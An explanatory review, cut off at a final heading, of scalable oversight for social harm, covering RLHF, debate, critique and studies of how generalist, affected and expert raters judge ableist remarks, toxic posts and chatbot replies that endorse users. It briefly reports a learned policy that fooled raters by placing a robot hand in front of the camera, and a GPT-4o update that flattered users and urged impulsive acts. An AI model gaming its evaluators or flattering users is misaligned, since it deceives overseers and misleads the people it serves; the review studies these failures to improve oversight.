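# Scalable oversight of social harm: can AI help raters judge harms they tend to miss?

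## What is scalable oversight, and why is social harm a different test for it?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose outputs they cannot reliably evaluate unaided. This matters because developers train and test these systems largely by having people judge their outputs, and people can correct only the faults they notice. Researchers have mostly tried the methods on exam questions, reading comprehension and other tasks with a known answer. Social harm, as distinct from factual error, is harm to people's standing, safety, relationships or wellbeing. The people best placed to notice it may be those it affects, or clinicians and others with relevant training, and raters often belong to neither group.

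### Training from human ratings

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. To turn it into an assistant, developers first show it examples of questions with good answers. Then they train it on people's judgements of its replies. This technique goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of a program's behaviour and fitted a reward function to their choices.

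With a language model, a rater sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a second model on them, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, r. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

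Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The language model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Suppose two replies are equally clear and friendly, but one contains a demeaning assumption that no rater notices. The raters split about evenly, so the formula gives the two replies about the same score, and training does not discourage the assumption. But if the assumption tends to accompany something raters like, and 60 per cent of them prefer the faulty reply, its score ends up about 0.4 higher and training makes the fault more common.

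*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, early example of scalable oversight. Christiano's team wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its success by watching a screen. The program learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The team kept the raters in charge and fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped them judge depth.

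Developers also use ratings to decide whether a new model is fit to release, so a fault missed in training can be missed again in testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. Before the launch, the company had told its testers to attend to tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy (the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trial comparisons liked it, and the company launched it. OpenAI later attributed the fault to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

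AI judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people, now do some of the rating. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings have little noise and more bias. He also lists exceptions where human raters are biased, such as their preference for long or flattering answers, which they easily pass on to the model. Social harm may be a larger exception. If most generalists overlook the same kind of insult, their error is systematic, and averaging over more of them won't remove it.

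### The methods

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask for supervision that stays reliable once models perform about as well as people, or better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar aim, and its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a long computer program works may still be able to tell whether a particular objection to it is sound. Both groups have in mind a model that knows more than its supervisor. But a rater may also need help with an ordinary reply, because she lacks the experience to see what is wrong with it.

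Sandwiching tests whether such help works. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts supervise the model with some form of assistance, and experts, who take no part until the end, then check how well the non-experts did. Cotra proposed the design in 2021 and gave the example of non-clinicians trying to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or a medical book. Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment, on exam questions and timed reading.

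In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?*, the hope is that a judge who cannot assess an answer directly can still see whether it stands up to challenge. One debater will often be defending a wrong answer as persuasively as it can, so the method depends on the truth being easier to defend.

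Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Nobody contradicts the consultant, so the difference between a judge's accuracy in debate and in consultancy roughly measures what the opponent contributes.

A critique is an AI-written comment that points out possible flaws in an output. The rater reads it alongside the output and decides for herself. She may ignore a good critique out of overconfidence or follow a bad one without question, and AISI says researchers need to measure both.

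### Three kinds of social harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover social harms, such as bias and surveillance, as well as catastrophes such as AI-enabled terrorism, because all are harms from AI systems. The category is broad, and the harms in it are not much alike.

For a study of ableism (prejudice against disabled people), *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) collected comments such as "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see". This comment contains no rude words and the speaker probably meant it kindly, but "even though" implies that one would expect less of a blind person. A disabled participant said of a similar remark, about being "so brave", that most disabled people do not want encouragement for doing what anyone does, like buying groceries.

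Reclaimed slurs present nearly the opposite problem, because the word is offensive on its face but a particular use of it may not be. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for words that have served to oppress a group and that some of its members have adopted as a sign of identity and solidarity. One example is "cripple", and disabled participants in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of social media moderation, worried about how AI filters would treat it. Two disabled friends can use the word as a joke or with pride, but from a hostile stranger it is abuse. A rater therefore needs to know who is speaking, to whom and why, and a single post without its thread often doesn't show this. She may let an insult through, or she may flag a friendly greeting and silence the people the rule was meant to protect. Belonging to the group does not settle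 the question either, because its members have different histories with the word.

For the last example, suppose a user tells a chatbot that her sister walked out of her birthday dinner because she cannot bear anyone else getting attention. The chatbot answers that this must have hurt, and that she deserves better than a sister who always has to be the centre of things. The first part of the reply comforts her, but the second treats the sister's motive as settled when the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call the first soothing and the second endorsing, and distinguish both from reframing, which means offering another way to look at what happened. They point out that someone who has been treated unfairly may need endorsement. The worry is that a warm reply will harden a grievance that a less obliging friend would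 have questioned. Any damage would come later, between the sisters, where a rater who has only the text cannot see it.

### Who does the rating

A generalist rater is a person hired to judge AI outputs or online posts who has no special training in the harm in question and no personal exposure to it. An affected rater belongs to the group that the content targets or concerns. A professional expert has training in the relevant harm, such as a clinician or a trust-and-safety specialist who deals with abuse on an online platform. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a collection of rated social media posts, distinguishes ingroup annotators, who identify with the group that a post targets, from outgroup annotators, who do not. The ingroup annotators count as affected raters, and the outgroup annotators will mostly be generalists.

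Affected raters and professional experts can disagree. A specialist who enforces a rule against slurs may remove a post that disabled readers take as banter. In the quarrel between the user and her sister, the user is an affected person and may find the endorsing reply very kind, while a counsellor may think it widens the family rift. The sister is also affected, but nobody will ask for her judgment. People disagree about which of these judgments should count.

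### Facts and standards

Most tests of scalable oversight have used questions whose answers do not depend on whom they affect. For example, an examiner can check in a textbook which organ produces insulin, without asking anyone who has diabetes.

A judgement of harm also has a factual part. The remark about fashion sense raises partly factual questions: what the words imply, how blind people usually take them, and whether hearing such remarks for years wears a person down. The answers may be hard to establish, but evidence bears on them. The rest of the judgement is a standard for what counts as harmful, and raters who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. The standard covers how much hurt is enough, whether good intentions excuse it, and how to weigh it against the speaker's freedom to talk naturally.

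The distinction matters because debate and critique work by giving a rater information and arguments. If a generalist never noticed the "even though", a critique can point it out, and if she then changes her verdict, it has plausibly corrected an error about meaning. But she may understand the remark just as blind readers do and still think it too slight to call harmful. In that case more facts will not help, and it is not obvious that she has made an error. If a debate then changes her verdict, the data will not show whether it gave her a reason she had overlooked or just wore her down.

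The line is arguably blurred. "Demeaning" both describes a remark and condemns it, and even an exam has conventions about which answers to accept as correct. One could also argue that questions of harm have right answers that are hard to find. AISI similarly assumes, for its own research problems, that an output's quality is knowable in theory, for instance because its consequences may be unambiguously good or bad. That seems reasonable for some social harms. If a chatbot's reply led a woman to break with her sister over a misunderstanding, few people would call the reply harmless.

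An experimenter, however, needs something to score raters against now, and cannot wait to see how each dispute turns out. Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of existing tests, so they did not need experts. For social harm, the nearest substitute for an answer key is a reference judgement, which is the verdict of a person or panel the researcher has chosen as the standard. A rater's score then measures agreement with that person or panel, and is only as good as their verdict.

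### Measuring agreement

Suppose a panel of affected raters and one generalist judge the same 100 posts, with the panel's verdict as the reference judgement. The counts are invented.

| | Panel: harmful | Panel: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist flags the post | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Generalist passes the post | 10 | 76 | 86 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful posts the generalist flags, here 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. Specificity is the share of harmless posts she passes, here 76 out of 80, or 95 per cent. Suvarna and colleagues would call the ten harmful posts she passed "missed harms" and the four harmless posts she flagged "amplified harms".

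She and the panel agree on 86 posts in 100, which sounds respectable until one notices that a rater who passed every post unread would agree on 80. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to her own rate of flagging:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

By chance, both would flag 0.20 × 0.14 of the posts and both would pass 0.80 × 0.86, so they would agree on 0.716 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, which is the score of the rater who passes everything.

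Several statistics related to kappa measure agreement between raters for other kinds of data. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements on a graded scale less than large ones, Krippendorff's alpha works with many raters and missing ratings, and the intraclass correlation suits numerical scores.

All of these measures need careful interpretation when harm is rare. If the generalist's sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 40 posts in 1,000 are harmful, raw agreement rises to 93 per cent while kappa falls to about 0.34. Weighted kappa also becomes unstable when a behaviour is uncommon, which is one reason Chi and colleagues have their raters record whether a behaviour is present separately from how strong it is.

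A high kappa also doesn't show that the raters are right. Two generalists who overlook the same ten posts and agree on the rest have a kappa of 1. Sensitivity and specificity, unlike kappa, depend on whose verdict the researcher treats as correct. If the generalist's verdict becomes the reference judgement in the table, the generalist's ten missed harms are counted instead as ten harms amplified by the panel, while kappa stays at 0.51.

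## Do generalist raters miss harms that affected people recognise?

The invented generalist in the table above missed ten harms and amplified four. Real generalists also miss harms, but with posts about several groups they more often make the opposite mistake and object to things that affected raters find harmless. The gap between generalists and affected raters is also easy to overstate, because members of the same group often disagree with one another.

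### Posts about eight groups

Suvarna and colleagues collected ratings of 6,822 posts about women or Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican or Muslim people. They recruited 828 raters in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Each post received three ratings from members of the group it was about (the ingroup) and three from other people (the outgroup). Raters scored how toxic the post would be to that group from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

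Ingroup and outgroup raters reached different verdicts on 27.5 per cent of the posts. In most of these cases the outgroup raters were the ones who judged the post harmful, which is the opposite of what we would expect if generalists mainly overlooked harm. Taking the ingroup's verdict as the reference, outgroup raters saw harm where there was none more often than they missed it in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. The two kinds of disagreement were roughly equally common in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Outgroup raters missed harm more often only in posts about Asian people.

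Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive about some of these groups, so that outsiders overestimate the harm. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because outgroup raters had to guess how other people would take a post. When unsure, they may have thought it safer to flag it.

All of the posts are synthetic. The statements come from Toxigen, a collection of remarks about minorities written by a language model. GPT-4o then invented Reddit discussions around them, placing each statement once in a hostile thread and once in a benign one. After ingroup raters checked the threads for realism, the researchers kept 4,302 posts with a discussion, alongside 2,520 statements without one.

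This allows a neat comparison because the same sentence appears in different contexts, but it removes much of what affected people might know and others might not. For example, the statement "All asians love kung fu movies" has no speaker, so raters can't tell whether an Asian teenager is teasing a friend or a stranger is sneering at him. The researchers also chose the statements so that about half were toxic by Toxigen's own scores. Most posts on a real platform are harmless, so there are far more chances to amplify harm and fewer to miss it.

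The invented discussions, which show how a remark was meant, reduced disagreement between ingroup and outgroup raters on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. The increase arose mainly because outgroup raters missed more harm once they had seen the thread. Overall, amplified harm was still more common than missed harm.

The ingroup panels were not representative of their groups either. For example, nine in ten of the Jewish raters were men, and nearly all the Black raters were Christian. Chance and colleagues object in general to comparing ingroups with outgroups, because it means treating the members of each group as if they saw things alike.

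### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Suppose that group membership makes no difference at all, and that every rater flags every post with a probability of 0.3. A panel of three flags a post when at least two of its members do, which happens with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Two such panels disagree when one flags the post and the other passes it:

2 × 0.216 × 0.784 ≈ 0.34

Two panels of identical raters would disagree on about 34 per cent of posts, more than the 27.5 per cent that Suvarna and colleagues found between ingroup and outgroup.

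This example exaggerates the noise because its raters flag posts regardless of content, while real raters respond to what a post contains. Flagging regardless of content would give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0, but Suvarna and colleagues report alphas from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

In a fairer illustration, some posts are worse than others. Each rater has a 75 per cent chance of flagging any post in the worst 40 per cent, and a 15 per cent chance of flagging any other post. Alpha is then about 0.36, within the reported range, and two identical panels still disagree on about 17 per cent of posts. If the chance of a flag varies more gradually from post to post, with alpha about the same, they disagree on closer to 24 per cent. On these assumptions, noise would account for well over half of the disagreement between ingroup and outgroup.

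However, noise does not explain the direction of the disagreement. Two identical panels would miss harm about as often as they amplified it. The surplus of amplified harm in posts about women, and of missed harm in posts about Asian people, is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5 per cent figure.

Suvarna and colleagues also ran a significance test and found a statistically significant difference between ingroup and outgroup ratings. But Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) warn in *GRASP* that the usual tests treat every rating as independent. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, 828 people gave about 40,000 ratings, nearly 50 each, and a severe rater is likely to give severe ratings most of the time. A few severe raters in one group could therefore make the groups look different.

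Suvarna and colleagues report no same-group control, which would show how much of the 27.5 per cent gap is due to group membership. Researchers would recruit a second panel of three ingroup raters for the same posts and count how often the two ingroup panels disagreed. If they disagreed on 20 per cent of posts, for instance, most of the gap would be the ordinary result of asking different people. A second outgroup panel would also be useful, since outsiders may be less consistent than insiders.

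Prabhakaran and colleagues offer a check that needs no new ratings. They shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and count how often a random grouping produces as large a gap as the real one.

Even with a same-group control, we would not know why people disagree. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) separate disagreement that shrinks when raters get more time, context or expertise from disagreement that remains because they hold different views. They add that one person may rate the same borderline comment differently on two occasions. Asking some raters to judge the same posts again would show how often this happens.

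### Earlier comparisons with real comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) compared how three pools of raters judged 25,500 comments posted under news stories. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. The raters were all Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool.

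With five raters from the same pool on each comment, one can measure agreement within pools as well as between them, which comes close to providing the missing control. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) did this for the toxicity ratings. Within pools, agreement was 0.24 for the control raters, 0.27 for the LGBTQ raters and 0.20 for the African American raters. Between pools, it was 0.21 for control and LGBTQ raters and 0.18 for control and African American raters.

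Dutta and colleagues then divided the agreement between two pools by the geometric mean of the agreement within each. A result of 1 would mean that raters agree with the other pool as much as with their own. The result was 0.82 for control and LGBTQ raters and 0.84 for control and African American raters. Agreement between pools was therefore 16–18% lower than agreement within them, which was already low, and most of the disagreement was between individuals. The gap may be wider for comments about the raters' own group, since a third of the sampled comments mentioned neither group.

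Later papers describe the direction of Goyal and colleagues' result inconsistently. Dutta and colleagues, for example, write that both the African American and the LGBTQ raters found the comments more toxic than the control pool did. In the original analysis, the African American and control pools did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings, and the LGBTQ pool was only slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic. The odds of a control rater calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater, so if LGBTQ raters flagged 20 comments in 100, control raters would flag about 19.

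The gaps were wider on some more specific questions. The control pool's odds of calling a comment a threat were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool. But control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to call a comment an insult, and slightly less likely than LGBTQ raters.

Goyal and colleagues also examined the comments on which a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, about 12 per cent of the total for each pairing. The control raters judged these comments more harshly. Based on average scores, they rated 7.2 per cent as toxic, against 4.5 per cent for African American raters, and 6.6 per cent against 5.3 per cent in the comparison with LGBTQ raters. A possible reason this differs from the overall result is that the odds count every individual rating, whereas these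 percentages count only comments whose average score crosses a threshold, so a few scattered objections can raise the odds without pushing a comment's average over it.

The disputed comments include errors of both kinds. One commenter pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters called this toxic and none of the control raters did. Another wrote sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control raters called that toxic and no African American rater did, perhaps because the African American raters took it as a complaint about racism. Four of the five control raters also flagged "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", which no LGBTQ rater found toxic. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the widest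 gaps, and with five raters in each group, chance alone would produce some splits like these. Still, a rater could plausibly misjudge them by reacting to the mention of a group and missing the speaker's attitude.

Goyal and colleagues report that an older study, Waseem (2016), also found generalists too quick to object. Its amateur raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel tweets as racist or sexist. This comparison assumes the activists' labels were correct. The activists also differed from the amateurs in knowledge and beliefs, so the result does not isolate the effect of belonging to a targeted group.

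All these raters judged remarks that people made, or might have made, about a group. Prabhakaran and colleagues examined ratings of a chatbot's conversations, which are closer to the material that AI developers need to check. Each of 104 American raters judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies. For each demographic group, the researchers divided members' agreement with one another by their agreement with non-members, so a ratio of 1 means that members agreed with one another as much as with everyone else.

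Neither age nor gender alone had a detectable effect. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was 1.14 for Latino raters and 1.26 for White men. Only the result for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed with one another less than with outsiders, with a ratio of 0.75. The conversations were not selected for being about the raters' own groups, so these differences are weak evidence about affected raters as such. They do suggest that a panel of generalists may judge a chatbot differently depending on who is on it.

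### Remarks about disability

The evidence of missed harm is clearer for comments that sound kind. Phutane and colleagues collected 175 ableist comments, including the one about a blind person's fashion sense, and 25 harmless ones. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each on separate ten-point scales for toxicity and ableism. They also gave four language models the same questions and ran the comments through three toxicity classifiers, which platforms use to detect abuse. The table gives the mean scores.

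| Rater | Ableist comments: toxicity | Ableist comments: ableism | Harmless comments: toxicity | Harmless comments: ableism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 2.53 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.06 | 3.21 |
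| Perspective (classifier) | 3.34 | – | 1.90 | – |
| Azure (classifier) | 3.39 | – | 1.34 | – |
| OpenAI (classifier) | 4.03 | – | 2.21 | – |

Non-disabled raters scored the ableist comments about one point lower than disabled raters did on both scales, but the two groups scored the harmless comments almost the same, so non-disabled raters were not simply using lower numbers throughout. They gave the ableist comments a mean toxicity score of 6.01, compared with 2.44 for the harmless ones. On average, they noticed that something was wrong but thought it less serious than disabled raters did. The averages do not show how many raters missed a given harm altogether, since counting them requires a cut-off between harmful and harmless. With a cut-off of 5, both groups' mean scores for the ableist comments would count as harmful.

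The choice of comments made this result more likely. Phutane and colleagues searched social media for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive or ableist, and took further examples from research on disabled people's experiences. A disabled person had therefore already objected to most of the comments, so the set contained many harms that outsiders might miss but few harmless remarks that they might wrongly condemn. Some of the 25 harmless comments had nothing to do with disability, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic, and few people would call those ableist. The study had little chance of finding the amplified harm that was so common in the posts about women and LGBTQ+ people.

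"Affected" is also a loose description of the disabled raters. About a third were blind or had low vision and about a quarter were autistic, so many must have rated remarks about disabilities they did not have. A panel of blind raters might have scored the fashion comment differently.

The models' scores depended heavily on the question. When Phutane and colleagues asked about ableism instead of toxicity, Claude's mean for the ableist comments rose from 6.50 to 8.23 and GPT-4's from 6.28 to 7.73, while the disabled raters' mean rose only from 7.07 to 7.15. Compared with the disabled raters, Claude and GPT-4 therefore appear to underrate the comments' toxicity and overrate their ableism. A developer who asked only about toxicity might conclude that the models could not recognise ableism, even though their low scores were partly due to the word "toxic".

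One comment in the set was "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart." Disabled raters gave it a mean toxicity score of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The commenter assumes that autistic people are all alike and tells one of them to be grateful for a condition that may make her life hard. Because the comment is worded as a compliment and isn't rude, a rater looking for hostility may miss the harm that a rater looking for stereotypes might notice.

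The comparison between people and models is not quite even, because the human raters received definitions of both terms and the models received neither. The raters' definition of toxicity included being "likely to make people leave a discussion", which may have led them to think about the comment's effect on its target. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

Asking about ableism also raised Claude's mean score for the harmless comments, from 2.53 to 3.62. Claude gave an ableism score of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and hurts them. Disabled raters gave that comment 1.33. Like the control raters who flagged the remark about gay relatives, the model flagged a comment that defended the group being discussed.

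### The same abuse with a different target

Comparisons between existing posts cannot show whether outsiders judge abuse aimed at a group differently or whether different groups attract different abuse. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, avoided this problem by keeping the words the same and changing the target. In five experiments with about 1,600 Americans in all, they showed participants mock comments below a news story and asked them to flag any they found offensive and would normally report.

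Each set contained 24 abusive comments, including calls to hang or gas the other side's supporters, and 24 mildly critical ones, such as a complaint that a party focuses on the wrong issues. In the experiment on party politics, some participants from each party saw all of these comments aimed at Democrats, and others saw them aimed at Republicans. The table gives the percentage of comments that participants flagged.

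| Subject of dispute | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 50.5 | 43.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Vaccination | 55.3 | 49.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Climate change | 56.5 | 48.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Abortion | 65.4 | 53.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Abortion, both sides in one feed | 60.4 | 56.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

In every experiment, participants flagged more of the abuse when it was aimed at their own side. The target each participant saw was chosen at random, so the difference must come from the relation between rater and target. But not all groups showed it. In the experiment on party politics, Republicans flagged 54.9 per cent of abuse against Republicans and 41.8 per cent of the same abuse against Democrats, while Democrats flagged both at almost the same rate.

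Participants were also quicker to flag mere criticism of their own side. In the first abortion experiment, they flagged 65 per cent of the comments that the researchers classed as abuse of their own side, and 54 per cent of those classed as abuse of the other side. They also flagged 5 per cent of the comments classed as criticism of their own side, compared with 1 per cent for the other side. Members of the target group caught more abuse because they objected more readily, which also led to more false alarms. These results do not suggest that they were better at telling abuse from criticism.

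These percentages don't carry over directly to disabled people or ethnic minorities. The groups in the experiments were political camps, and the raters from the other camp were opponents, whereas a generalist may have no feelings about the group. People also don't need experience of abuse to understand a call to hang someone, so those who let such comments pass had probably understood them and decided not to report them. With remarks like the one about autism, the more likely problem is that the rater doesn't notice anything to report.

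The gap was smallest, at about four points, when participants saw abuse of both sides in the same feed. Enock and colleagues suggest that professional moderators, who see abuse of many groups every day, may be less partial than ordinary users, but the study did not test this.

Generalists therefore miss harms only for some groups and some kinds of content. They are most likely to miss harm in remarks that sound friendly. They also overestimate harm, most often when a post merely mentions a group or repeats an insult to condemn it. An assistant that only points out possible harms might help a generalist judge the comment about autism, but it could make her worse at judging posts about women or gay people, to which she may already object too often.

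## Do professional experts see harms that users and lay raters miss?

Generalists seem most likely to overlook harm in text that sounds friendly, such as a chatbot's reply consoling an upset user. The user may overlook it too, since the reply takes her side. Counsellors and therapists appear to notice some things that other readers miss, but the evidence comes from very few of them, and the behaviour they noticed is only sometimes harmful. Trust-and-safety specialists also object to more chatbot replies than ordinary raters do, partly because they are applying company rules.

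### Replies that take the user's side

Chi and colleagues gathered 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers checked the replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. A reply could endorse by agreeing with the user's explanation of events, agreeing with the user's moral view of the people involved, or heightening the emotion. The reply about the birthday dinner agreed with both the user's explanation and her moral view of her sister.

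Playing either a friend or a therapist made the replies more soothing. But compared with its replies without instructions, GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and endorsed less and reframed more as a therapist. It agreed with the user's explanation 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

Chi and colleagues recruited two people with clinical training from a university counselling programme, who judged 60 of the replies without knowing which role GPT-5.6 had played. The researchers also asked 94 American adults on Prolific to each read one post with its three replies, mark which behaviours were present in the replies and rate their helpfulness. These adults judged replies to strangers' problems, so they resemble hired generalists more than users.

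About three generalists rated each reply, and the majority decided whether a behaviour counted as present. Where the two experts agreed, their verdict was the reference judgement. The 60 replies and three kinds of endorsement gave 180 judgements, and both experts found endorsement in 30 of them. The generalist majority caught 18 of those 30, a sensitivity of 60 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 75). Specificity was 86 per cent. The table also shows the results for soothing and reframing, and agreement as weighted kappa.

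| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist majority: sensitivity | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Generalist majority: specificity | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Generalists' average with experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

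Generalists found endorsement harder to spot than soothing or reframing, even with a checklist that asked about it. Chi and colleagues call the generalists' pattern conservative, because they often missed endorsement but were much less likely to report it where it was absent. False alarms may still have been as common as misses, because most replies contain no endorsement. If the experts agreed that it was absent in 100 of the other 150 judgements and split on the remaining 50, a specificity of 86 per cent would mean 14 false alarms, against 12 misses. In the undisputed cases, the generalists would have reported 32 endorsements and the experts 30, but only 18 would have been the same.

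### How reliable is the experts' verdict?

The panel had only two experts, and their agreement on endorsement had a kappa of only 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Leaving out the cases they disputed helps, since the rest should be the clearest examples. But it also guarantees each expert a perfect score on the 30 endorsements, because only cases they agreed on were kept. A third counsellor would probably miss some of them. If she caught 24, for example, the gap between generalists and professionals would be six endorsements instead of twelve.

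The confidence interval is also too narrow because the cases are not independent. The 60 replies answered only 20 posts, and one reply could account for up to three of the 30 endorsements.

Chi and colleagues used the scores of one AI judge, Qwen3.8-Max, to choose a sample with many high-scoring and many low-scoring replies for endorsement. Raters can agree more easily on such a sample than on a typical batch. The sample probably also contains few examples of any kind of endorsement that Qwen tends to overlook.

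On endorsement, both AI judges agreed more closely with the experts' average than the experts did with each other. Chi and colleagues point out that this does not make them better judges than the experts, because averaging two people's scores evens out individual differences and makes the result easier to match. Comparing the AI judges with the generalists is fairer, since both are measured against the experts' average. Agreement with that average was 0.41 for the generalists' average, 0.63 for Qwen and 0.65 for Claude. Claude's result is more reassuring than Qwen's because Claude's scores played no part in choosing the replies. But the AI judges used the full scoring guide and the generalists a simplified one, so some of the difference may come from the instructions.

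The experts recorded whether a reply endorsed the user's view, not whether it should have. Endorsement is sometimes what a user needs, so even a perfect count of endorsements would not measure harm. The 12 endorsements that generalists overlooked are missed harms only if those replies did some damage or were likely to. Chi and colleagues looked only at the first reply to each post and did not follow what happened to anyone afterwards. Their worry about hardened grievances is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with research on friends who go over the same troubles together until both feel worse.

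### Therapists' ratings and users' ratings

The generalists gave the friend replies an average helpfulness rating of 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the therapist replies 2.78. Chi and colleagues conclude that a favourable rating reveals little about how much a reply endorses the user's explanation. But the generalists may still have noticed the endorsement and objected to it, because even a large penalty would barely change the averages. Suppose the friend replies in this test agreed with the user's explanation 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies, as they did in the full collection, and every rater took off a whole point for each reply that agreed. The friend average would fall by only 0.13 relative to the therapist average, which is too small a change for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Comparing the helpfulness scores of individual replies with and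 without endorsement would be more informative.

Chi and colleagues report no helpfulness ratings from their experts, so the experts might have liked the friend replies just as much. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked professionals for such ratings. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where licensed therapists answer mental health questions, and paired one therapist's answer to each with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They then asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate both answers to three of the questions, without telling them that AI had written any of the answers.

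Both groups preferred the AI answers overall and rated them clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists also rated them more professionally acceptable. With only 23 therapists, many of these differences would not remain significant after a strict statistical correction, but they all favor the AI answers. The therapists who wrote the original answers were posting on a message board and may have taken less care than they would with a patient.

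The same therapists were wary of AI when the researchers asked about it directly. Only about a quarter would recommend it to patients even for general information, and 70 per cent were "extremely unlikely" to recommend it for the sort of advice given in a therapy session. Many worried about incorrect or harmful content. But the researchers had read all the answers before the therapists rated them to make sure that none was harmful, so the experiment did not test whether therapists catch dangerous advice that users miss.

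It does suggest that clinical training alone may not lead a reader to mark down a warm reply. Chi and colleagues gave their experts a list of behaviours to find, which included endorsement. The therapists in the Counsel Chat study judged whether an answer was encouraging, respectful and likeable, and a reply that takes the user's side may well be all three. In the study of ableist comments, Claude and GPT-4 gave much higher scores when the researchers asked about ableism rather than toxicity. Professionals may also need a specific question before their training affects their ratings.

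### What users prefer

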